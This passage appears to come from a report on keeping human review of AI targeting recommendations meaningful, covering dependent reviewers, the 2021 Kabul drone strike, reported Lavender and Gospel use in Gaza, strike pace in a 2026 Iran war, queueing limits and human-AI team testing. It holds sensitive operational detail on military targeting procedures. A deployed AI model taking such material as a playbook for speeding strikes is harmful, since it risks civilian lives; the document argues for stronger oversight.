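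Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch (2023) examined the second person's effort more closely. They asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2.

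The partners' miss rate was therefore 34 percent, against 16 percent for people working alone. Yang and Park's formula gives a dependence of about 21 percent, between THERP's moderate and high levels. This is a rough figure from a small experiment, but both groups faced the same five defects, so harder cases cannot explain the difference.

The partners searched almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high, so they did not seem lazy. Cymek and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention to the boards as they looked. A log of opened files would not have revealed the problem.

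Two relaxed reviewers can do worse than one careful reviewer. Suppose a person working alone misses 10 percent of wrong labels, but each member of a pair misses 20 percent because they count on each other. If their errors are independent, 4 percent of wrong labels get past both, which is still an improvement. If they mostly miss the same labels, 12 percent could get past both.

One remedy is to avoid telling people that somebody else has checked or will check the target, but this is hard to keep up in a small headquarters where everyone knows the procedure. It is more practical to give each person a separate question to answer and sign for. One might identify the building while the other looks for civilians, so neither can assume the other has done the same work. But each question then gets only one check, so the riskiest targets still need a second person to check the identification.

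### What aircrews do

Two pilots cannot check each other independently, because they share a cockpit and often have only a few seconds to respond. Airlines try to improve this shared check through crew resource management, which consists of training and procedures for using the knowledge of everyone in the cockpit. It grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop, after investigators had traced several crashes to crews whose junior members noticed a problem but did not press it.

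One pilot flies while the other is assigned to monitor. The monitoring pilot compares the instruments with the plan and calls out differences in standard words, such as when the aircraft's speed or height is outside a set limit. The flying pilot has to answer. Under a common rule, if two challenges bring no adequate response, the monitoring pilot takes control. At many airlines either pilot can also order a landing abandoned, and the other must comply without arguing first.

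These procedures make it easier for a junior crew member to speak, because a scripted call is part of the job, not a personal criticism. They also limit how long a captain can ignore the call. In its 1994 study of 37 serious American airline accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board found failures to monitor or challenge in 31, and the captain was flying in most of the 37.

The evidence that the training changes behaviour is fairly good. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on participants' attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on their knowledge. They had too little data to say whether the training prevented accidents, which are rare and have many causes.

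Hospitals provide evidence closer to the outcome that matters. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that surgical deaths fell by 18 percent at 74 American veterans' hospitals whose teams had taken similar training, and by 7 percent at 34 that had not yet taken it. The trained hospitals also introduced briefings and checklists, and researchers did not randomly assign hospitals to the training, so the training may account for only part of the difference.

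A right to stop also does little if people seldom use it. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandon only about 3 percent of landings in which the aircraft is outside the limits for a safe approach. Most of the rest end without harm, which probably teaches crews that they can ignore the limits.

For a strike on a moving vehicle, a targeting cell could copy the assigned roles. One person would watch only for civilians, friendly forces and breaks in tracking, and would take no part in finding the target or choosing the weapon. They would give warnings in fixed words, and anyone on the network could call "stop". The call would suspend the attack at once, without first going up the chain of command, as the warning about the USS Gettysburg's missiles had to. The staff should practise stopping attacks, and commanders should thank people for false alarms.

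### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces had received warnings of another attack involving a similar car.

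Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. The staff had spotted Ahmadi's car near a place they associated with the Islamic State and followed it for about eight hours. From then on, they interpreted what they saw as part of a plot. Ahmadi drove around the city, collected colleagues and loaded containers into the car. The staff took the containers for explosives and thought a computer bag also fit the threat. Reporters later found that he had been carrying water home.

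None of these observations was strong evidence by itself, since white Corollas are common in Kabul and many people carry bags. They seemed to add up because the staff interpreted each one in light of the earlier ones. Having several people watch the same video over eight hours may have felt like several checks, but they had all started from the same account.

Said concluded that errors in carrying out the strike combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an "honest mistake". The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child in real time. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians only seconds before the missile hit.

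He recommended giving some people in the strike cell the job of arguing against the prevailing interpretation, a practice known as red-teaming. In Kabul, such a team might have asked what an aid worker's day would look like and noticed that it would closely resemble what the cell was seeing. It could have looked up the addresses where the car stopped, one of which was the aid organisation's office.

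Swain and Guttmann mention that one person's failure can occasionally make another person less likely to fail, for example when the two are rivals. They left this out of their formulas because it was rare in power plants, where people usually cooperate. Assigning an opponent is an attempt to create some of that rivalry.

Experiments suggest assigning a devil's advocate works less well than real disagreement. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more broadly when one member sincerely disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2002 that contrived dissent did less than genuine dissent to stop groups from favouring information that supported their first choice. People can easily discount an objection when they know someone was assigned to make it.

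A red team should therefore do its own research as well as argue. It needs access to the original video, someone who knows the local area and the power to delay the strike while it checks an alternative. A blind check would also help. During those eight hours, the staff could have shown an hour of the video to an analyst who knew nothing of the plot and asked what the driver was doing. Without the relevant threat intelligence, that analyst might miss a real bomber. But if the analyst sees only a man running errands, the commander learns that the case depends on the background story and not on the video.

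### When a second AI model counts

If another AI model does the second check, it may make the same mistakes as the first because both learned from similar images, or because one company built both on the same underlying model. A second model would be much cheaper than a human reviewer, though, and it would not get tired or defer to a colonel. Designers could also easily withhold the first model's answer from it.

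In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, partly because different people had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

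Language models also tend to make the same errors as one another. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the second model from another supplier is not enough to make the check independent.

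Staff can measure whether a second model is independent for their purpose by running both models on local images with known contents and counting how often the second is wrong on images the first got wrong. Suppose each model mislabels 100 of 1,000 images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about ten of the same images. If both are wrong on 60, the second model misses 60 percent of the first one's errors, which is worse than THERP's high dependence. Overall agreement is a poor measure because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 80 percent of the images whether or not they share errors.

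Even a model that passes this test can repeat the first model's mistakes if both use the same input. If a target folder wrongly labels the school as a naval building, two very different language models that summarise the folder will both repeat the error. A decoy that looks real in camera images may fool every model that uses them, but not one that uses radar or heat.

A second model is more useful when it has a different question and different data. One model could classify a building from military imagery while another searches maps, business listings and school websites for signs that civilians use it. These models are less likely to fail for the same reason than two classifiers using the same image.

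The second model should also raise its objection without being asked, because a person who does not suspect a problem has no reason to ask about it. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues gave 23 pilots one of two assistants in simulated flights based on real accidents. Both assistants had the same documents, but one answered questions while the other monitored the flight and gave short warnings unprompted. In a take-off with a failing engine, none of the pilots with the question-answering assistant stopped in time, compared with 80 percent of those with the warning system. The study was small, and the warning system drew on reports of past accidents, so it was well suited to these flights.

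### A design for the second check

A second checker needs to use different evidence from the first reviewer, reach a finding before seeing the first reviewer's answer, and be outside that reviewer's chain of command. There also needs to be a rule for what happens when the two disagree. The details depend on how much time the staff have.

| | Suspected arms warehouse | Suspected launcher on a road |
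|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Imagery from another date or sensor, and records that do not come from the same original report | Another sensor, or another angle on the same vehicle |
| Blind first finding | The checker answers "What is this building used for?" without seeing the nomination, label or summary | The checker answers "What is this vehicle?" without hearing the discussion of it |
| Chain of command | An analyst in another agency or headquarters | An analyst on call in another cell, who does not report to the strike commander |
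| If the findings differ | No attack until new evidence resolves the difference | No attack. The staff keep tracking and look for a clearer view |

When only one picture is usable, a second analyst should still look at it, but the screen should show the commander that both analysts used the same source. The commander can then wait for another source or knowingly accept the risk.

Separate command matters because an analyst whose superior wants more targets may hesitate to object. The second checker's superior should therefore not be responsible for the number of strikes, and the strike commander should have no say in the checker's appraisal or promotion. Outsiders often know less about the area, but their independence may outweigh this. If the first reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, adding an independent outsider who misses 20 percent would leave 2 percent undetected, compared with 5.5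 percent for an equally skilled colleague who strongly tends to miss the same errors as the first reviewer.

After both people have locked their answers, the software can show each person the other's answer, and show both answers to the commander. The two may then discuss the case, because one may know something useful that the other doesn't. But the original answers should stay on the record. A change towards "launcher" should again require new evidence, and a senior officer's certainty does not count as new evidence.

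A majority vote would settle disagreements quickly, but reviewers would approve more wrong labels. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 10 percent of wrong labels and refuses 10 percent of correct ones. If two reviewers must both approve, they approve 10 of 1,000 wrong labels and refuse 190 of 1,000 correct ones. If a third reviewer with the same error rates breaks ties, the group approves 28 wrong labels and refuses 28 correct ones. Voting reduces total mistakes but nearly triples the number that can lead to an accidental engagement.

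For buildings and most vehicles, the staff should require both reviewers to approve an attack and use any disagreement to decide what to look at next. If one reviewer sees launch tubes and the other sees pipes, a view from the side may settle it. A person outside both chains of command can judge whether the new evidence resolves the difference, but should not simply choose between the two opinions. If time runs out before the difference is resolved, the staff should not attack. Incoming missiles are an exception, handled under rules a commander has set in advance.

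The rate of disagreement also shows whether the second check is adding anything. Staff can measure it by inserting labels they know to be wrong. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of these labels, they should disagree on 18 percent if they are independent, but only 9 percent at high dependence. If they never disagree and still let some of the wrong labels through, the second reviewer is repeating the first one's mistakes.

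## Matching the number of targets to the time for review

An independent second check roughly doubles the time needed for review. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 recommendations a day and the written procedure allows 15 minutes to review each one. Checking each recommendation once takes 250 hours, which 21 people could just cover in 12-hour shifts with no breaks, phone calls or waiting for images to load. A second check brings the total to 500 hours and 42 people. If each person spends nine hours of the shift reviewing, which is still a lot, the staff needs 28 reviewers for one check and 56 for two.

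Now suppose an upgrade triples the tool's output and nobody hires more reviewers. The 21 reviewers still have about 250 hours between them, which is now only five minutes per recommendation, even if the procedure still requires 15. They can let recommendations pile up, discard some unread, or review each one faster. A commander who wants more strikes will notice a backlog or discarded recommendations at once, but may never notice that reviews have become shorter.

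### How a queue builds up

Delays start well before the reviewers run out of hours, because recommendations arrive unevenly. A drone finds a convoy, or a batch of satellite images comes in, and twenty appear together. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single reviewer:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour, μ is the average number the reviewer can review per hour, and W is the average time in hours from a case's arrival to the end of its review. If a review takes 15 minutes on average, μ is 4.

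| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours |
| 4 or more | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

A reviewer's idle time keeps cases from waiting long, though a manager may see it as waste. If a reviewer is busy for three-quarters of the shift, filling most of the remaining quarter adds 20 percent to the output but makes each case take two and a half times as long, including the wait for review.

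The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take much longer than others, and that the reviewer takes them in order. Sharing a queue reduces delays a great deal. When ten reviewers draw from one list and are each busy 90 percent of the time, they finish a case about 25 minutes after it arrives, on average. But a surge can still create a long backlog. If 60 cases an hour arrive for two hours and the ten reviewers can clear 40 an hour, 40 cases are waiting at the end. When arrivals fall back to 36 an hour, the backlog takes another ten hours to clear.

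The formula also assumes that reviewers never speed up, which is its least realistic part. If the reviewer who receives 3.6 cases an hour cuts each review from 15 minutes to seven and a half, the average time falls from 2.5 hours to about 14 minutes. Anyone who tracks only delays will see a great improvement, even though each case gets half as much review time.

### The pace in Iran

The United States announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war against Iran, Katrina Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare, or about 340 a day.

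These figures alone don't show that review was hasty. At 15 minutes per check, two checks on each of 340 targets take 170 hours, which 19 people could manage at about nine hours each. The first day's targets would have needed 500 hours, but a country that chooses when to start a war can do that work beforehand. Having the time does not guarantee that anyone will use it, as the outdated record behind the Minab strike showed. The true load was higher than these estimates, because reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

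Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a bolder claim in an interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that in the 2003 Iraq war, 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets, and that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had 168 hours, or about five minutes per target. In 2003, even 50 people working 40-hour weeks would have had about 52 hours per target.

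Sankar has software to sell, was speaking loosely, and was describing planning rather than review. But if software has removed most of the days in which planners might have noticed an error by chance, reviewers have more errors to find. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that reviewers need enough time, training, authority and institutional support to question a recommendation. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough.

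### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed and most disputed accounts of hurried review come from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They concern two systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post for an investigation that the NZ Herald republished.

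A 2021 book published under a pen name described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) identified its author as the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit. Gospel greatly sped up the finding of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day, the NZ Herald reports. The Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or nearly 430 a day.

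Approval seems to have limited the pace of strikes at first. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) relays an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

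Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the markings were errors. That check would catch only the errors in which Lavender had marked a woman.

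According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of the same investigation, staff had checked samples of the list by hand for two weeks and stopped when a sample was 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it, and only checking each person could identify them. Under the threshold formula, attacking people who are 90 percent likely to be militants treats a wrong strike as only nine times as bad as a missed one, leaving aside harm to anyone else in the house.

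The army probably had enough staff to review each name for more than 20 seconds. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name and 9,250 hours at 15 minutes a name. The NZ Herald reports that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working round the clock. If 100 of them had reviewed names for nine hours a day, they would have finished in 11 days at 15 minutes a name. The newspaper also reports that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. At five hours a name, the same 100 people would have needed nearly seven months. To check everyone that carefully, the army would have had to attack far fewer people.

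Later reporting focused more on how much certainty commanders accepted. Two people told the Washington Post that the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction dropped from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some units attacked people without any corroboration. Another person thought it was acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." Senior commanders also did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not have known which ones needed closer review.

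The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The dispute revived in September 2026, when *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. An Israeli military official who had not seen the full film responded in *IDF* (i24NEWS, 2026) that AI neither produces target lists nor approves strikes. The official said that targeting has seven stages, including verification by a separate intelligence officer, legal review and a commander's decision, and that the people in the film had worked only in the first.

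Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the newspapers' and the military's accounts partly compatible. A directive can require an independent examination, and an officer under pressure can still spend 20 seconds on it. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with three people's descriptions of how Lavender scores people. The official's best point is that an analyst in the first stage cannot know what happened later. But lawyers and commanders mostly weigh the plan and the expected harm, so a wrong name that passes a brief verification may well pass the later stages too. Records of how long verification took would settle much of the argument. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully test the claims until the IDF opens its systems to outsiders, though it judges that Israel used AI more for speed than accuracy.

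Abraham and Szor maintain that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. Where that is true, the deaths were not accidental engagements, and longer reviews would not have prevented them, because review helps only commanders who want to avoid such accidents.

### When waiting costs lives

Commanders often have good reasons to hurry. Manson told Democracy Now! that Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after American analysts found it in Ukraine. The target would have waited more than two hours on average in the ordinary queue of a single reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time.

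Troops in danger may have even less time. In June 2024, a vehicle carrying rescued hostages and Israeli soldiers got stuck in Gaza, and the military had minutes to save them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the IDF acknowledges that more mistakes can happen in such operations because people have less time to understand the whole battlefield.

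Speed may also have value across a whole campaign. Klare reports that American officials value Maven because rapid strikes keep Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that finding enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. That may be true of air defences and missile units, but it is little reason to rush the review of one warehouse, because striking the wrong building does not shorten the war.

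Staff can therefore sort cases by the consequences of a delay and whether anyone could make up for them later. Nobody can undo a mistaken attack, so any case that can wait should get a full review.

| Case | What an hour's delay may cost | How to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers under fire from a building | Their lives | At once, by reviewers whom the staff keep free for emergencies |
| Missile launcher on a road | A launch, or the loss of the target | By the same reviewers, with both identifications under way at the same time |
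| Radar at a guarded air-defence base | Aircraft, once the operation has begun | In full before the operation, with a new image on the day |
| Suspected arms warehouse in a town | Usually nothing | In full, in the ordinary queue |
| Suspected fighter at home with his family | Usually little, unless he is about to attack | In full, with the most time, because the strike will probably kill others too |

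An emergency review lane soon fills with cases that are not emergencies, because everyone wants a quick answer. Staff should record why each case was considered urgent and later check how many of those targets were still in place an hour after the request. If most were, people are using the lane to avoid the normal queue.

### Capping the number of recommendations

The simplest way to protect the length of a review is to limit how many recommendations reach the reviewers. Suppose a staff has 30 reviewers who can each work nine hours a day, and it keeps a fifth of those 270 hours free for surges, leaving 216. If the two checks on each recommendation take half an hour altogether, the software may release up to 432 recommendations a day. If the day's cases are mostly buildings in towns and need two hours each, it may release up to 108.

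The software should hold back the rest so that reviewers do not see a growing backlog. Staff should choose which targets to release based on their military importance and how soon they might disappear, not on the tool's confidence score. Warnings about civilians or friendly forces should reach people immediately and not count towards the cap.

A recommendation held in a queue also goes out of date. If the evidence on a building expires after three days, a recommendation that waits four days needs a new image and a new assessment. Long queues therefore create extra work, and deleting old recommendations is often better than storing them.

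A cap will sometimes delay a justified strike, which may benefit an enemy. To reduce delays, the commander can add reviewers or have software gather the images and records so that each review takes less time. Before lowering the 15-minute allowance, the staff should show that reviewers catch as many errors in the shorter time. The cap should be set by someone who is not evaluated on the number of strikes. An Israeli source quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues described the opposite arrangement: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate."

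### Rules for stopping and for staying undisturbed

A cap on the number of targets does not help when time runs out on a single case. The staff then needs a rule that an unfinished check means no strike. Cases involving missile defence or troops under fire need their own rules, which a commander sets beforehand.

Airlines have a similar rule for landing. A stabilised approach meets a short list of conditions by a set height, commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. In the Flight Safety Foundation's recommended version, the aircraft must be on the correct path, with its wheels and flaps set for landing and its checklists complete. Its speed must be between its target landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it should normally be descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. If any condition fails at or below the set height, the crew must go around, which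 means climbing away and either trying again or diverting.

This rule means that when the crew are busiest and most want to land, they don't have to judge whether landing would be dangerous. They only have to notice that a number is wrong. A targeting staff could set a similar gate ten minutes before the planned launch against a fixed site. For the target to pass, both reviewers must have finished and agreed, the newest image must be within its age limit, and no objection may be open. Somebody must have checked the no-strike list and the positions of friendly forces since they last changed. If any condition is not met, the aircraft does not attack that target. It can attack another target that has passed the gate, or go home.

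Pilots who are outside these limits usually land anyway. Many told the Foundation that they found the criteria unrealistic, and the Foundation also found that managers did little about breaches. It recommended criteria that crews would find more believable. The pressure to go ahead could be even stronger in a headquarters, with a general watching and an aircraft running short of fuel. A staff should keep its list short enough that people respect every item. The software should withhold the launch order until each item is complete, and a senior officer should look into every override.

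Airlines also protect pilots' attention. In 1974, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed short of the runway at Charlotte, North Carolina, after its crew had chatted about politics and used cars during the approach. In 1981, the Federal Aviation Administration introduced the sterile cockpit rule, which limits crews to the tasks and conversation needed to operate the aircraft safely during taxiing, take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. Crews do not always obey this rule either, and some have reported their own breaches.

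Target reviewers need the same protection, particularly from superiors who ask when they will finish. A supervisor can take calls and messages for them until the review is over. Reviewers also need breaks. The psychologist Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s that people watching a clock hand for rare irregular jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Screening lorries for a 12-hour shift is likely to have a similar effect, so staff should alternate screening with other work.

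### Signs that reviewers are only signing

Overloaded reviewers rarely say that they have stopped checking targets, and they may not realise it. The software's records can show signs of this, although each sign may also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The tool is very accurate here | Compare refusals with the tool's error rate in local tests |
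| Reviews get shorter | Software now gathers the evidence faster | Check whether reviewers still complete the same steps |
| Evidence stays unopened | The reviewer already knows the site | See whether the same happens at unfamiliar sites |
| Reviews speed up when the queue is long | The waiting cases happen to be easy | Have another person review a sample again without time pressure |

An approval rate is informative only when compared with the tool's error rate. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations and the reviewers approve 990. They have rejected only ten, so they have approved at least 90 of the wrong ones. If the tool is wrong in only five of 1,000, the same approval rate may be reasonable.

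Average review times can hide rushed reviews. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 900 cases and two hours on each of the other 100, the average is more than 12 minutes. Staff should instead count the reviews that were too short for anyone to have looked at the evidence. If opening and reading three images takes at least 90 seconds, a reviewer who approved a target in 20 seconds did not read all three.

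These figures should go to someone outside the strike commander's chain of command, and the response should not depend on a meeting. For example, if reviewers left evidence unopened in more than 5 percent of the cases they approved in an hour, the software could halve the number of cases it releases in the next hour and return the affected cases for a new review before any aircraft takes off.

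## Testing and training people and tool together

Records of which files reviewers opened and how long they took can show that they are rushing, but measuring how many wrong recommendations they approve requires a test that deliberately includes some. A supplier can measure the tool's accuracy and an instructor can measure the reviewer's, but those two figures do not predict how well the reviewer and tool will perform together.

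### Why separate scores mislead

Suppose a tool answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer working alone answers 800 correctly. If they never make a mistake on the same question, they disagree 300 times. The final number of right answers can then range from 700, if the reviewer settles every disagreement wrongly, to 1,000, if the reviewer settles them all correctly. If the reviewer's mistakes include all 100 of the tool's, the best they can do together is 900.

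*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In two of the studies, clinicians and AI were about equally accurate on their own, but the joint results were very different.

| | Knee MRI scans | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
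| Clinicians alone were right | 76% | 79% |
| AI alone was right | 80% | 78% |
| Final decision was right | 77% | 88% |
| Clinician wrong, AI right: clinician switched to the right answer | 46 of 284 (16%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Clinician right, AI wrong: clinician kept the right answer | 202 of 223 (91%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Both groups resisted wrong advice about equally well, but the radiologists reading MRI scans also turned down most of the correct advice. These counts look more like stubbornness than the effect Campagner and colleagues suggest, in which a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study with a similar result, in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and did no better on average. The X-ray study used only 12 images, so its 88 percent figure is uncertain.

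For accidental engagements, the most useful figure is how often the final answer was still wrong after a person reviewed an AI error. In the MRI study, this happened in 103 of the 306 cases where the AI was wrong. In 82 of those 103, the clinician had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so better resistance to advice could have prevented at most 21 errors. A targeting staff that found the same pattern would need better images or a second reviewer more than warnings about automation bias.

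### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

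The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

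*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

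Overall accuracy usually counts a missed launcher and a bombed school as one error each, so these results alone don't justify removing the reviewer whenever the tool is more accurate. According to the 2024 analysis, people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested people with an AI tool that was sometimes badly wrong. The 462 participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Each looked at ten intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or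 neither.

The three researchers report the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI at telling emergencies from other cases. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. A drop of more than 100 percent apparently means participants were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Without AI, participants easily handled some of the cases where the predictions were misleading. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted it.

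An average would hide this danger. Suppose a tool is right in nine cases out of ten and improves people's performance by 60 percent in those cases, but worsens it by 110 percent in the tenth. Performance still improves by 43 percent on average, so a report that gave only the average would recommend buying the tool.

Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore want any test in a safety-critical field to at least measure people and AI together and include a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly, with separate results for each. They also warn against only patching the failures that a test reveals, because every test misses some. They would rather help people notice and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

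Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated old cases instead of treating patients. The researchers also promote their own testing method, so they have some interest in the conclusion. But the two requirements are sensible even if the effect is much smaller in trained targeting staff.

### How nuclear regulators test a control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already expects companies to test people and equipment together. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) sets out how NRC staff should judge whether a company has designed a control room to suit the people who will run it. The review starts with how work is divided between operators and automation. Stein explains that the designer must justify each decision to automate a task and show that operators can take over if the automation fails.

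Integrated system validation comes near the end and tests the whole control room. Crews like those who will run the plant work in a realistic simulator, with the real procedures and the planned number of staff. The scenarios include normal operation, accidents, and failures of the instruments and displays. Testers record whether the plant stays within its limits, whether the crew completes the necessary tasks, how well they understand the situation, and how heavy their workload is. The designers set the pass marks beforehand. People who helped design the control room should not take part, because they know too well how it is supposed to work.

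A targeting staff could do the same with a full cell, including the analysts, the lawyer, the commander and the crew that fires. Testers could give them an outdated target folder, break the link to the no-strike list or switch off friendly-force tracking, and see whether anyone notices before approval.

A targeting cell would need regular retesting, because staff change and skills fade. Licensed operators at American nuclear reactors take an operating test every year, partly in a simulator, and a written examination at least every two years. Those who fail must retrain and pass before they return to licensed work. A targeting cell would also need a retest after any major software update, since people tend to check a better tool less. Harvard's D3 Institute describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI worked faster and delegated more to it, while those with a visibly flawed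 one stayed watchful.

### Why people miss rare errors

A person reviewing the output of an accurate AI tool is looking for errors that seldom appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for hammers and other tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

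People had learned that "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer, and they gave up searching sooner. Some misses may also have come from hasty key presses. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer, but many misses remained in later experiments with harder searches. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval is easy and may catch some slips.

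Airports have the same problem, because hardly any bags contain a bomb. Many use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was artificial. It also alerts the screener to a miss and records it. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and managers learn how many each person catches.

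### Why seeded errors must stay out of live queues

Stein recommends periodic blind tests with deliberately inserted errors for nuclear safety reviews, and treats a falling detection rate as an early sign of over-reliance. A nuclear review takes months, so there is plenty of time to remove an inserted error. Inserting false targets into a targeting queue is riskier because there may not be enough time to remove them.

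Missing an artificial gun at an airport is harmless because the bag contains no gun, but a reviewer who misses a false target in a live queue has approved an attack. Someone would then have to withdraw it before it reached a weapon, and that step could fail. The tactical director in 2003 likewise expected another decision before any Patriot battery fired.

Live tests would also encourage reviewers to explain away real doubts. An officer who noticed a playground beside a supposed barracks might think that the trainers had put it there and that they would cancel the strike. Exercises should therefore run on separate computers with no connection to weapons or the live target database.

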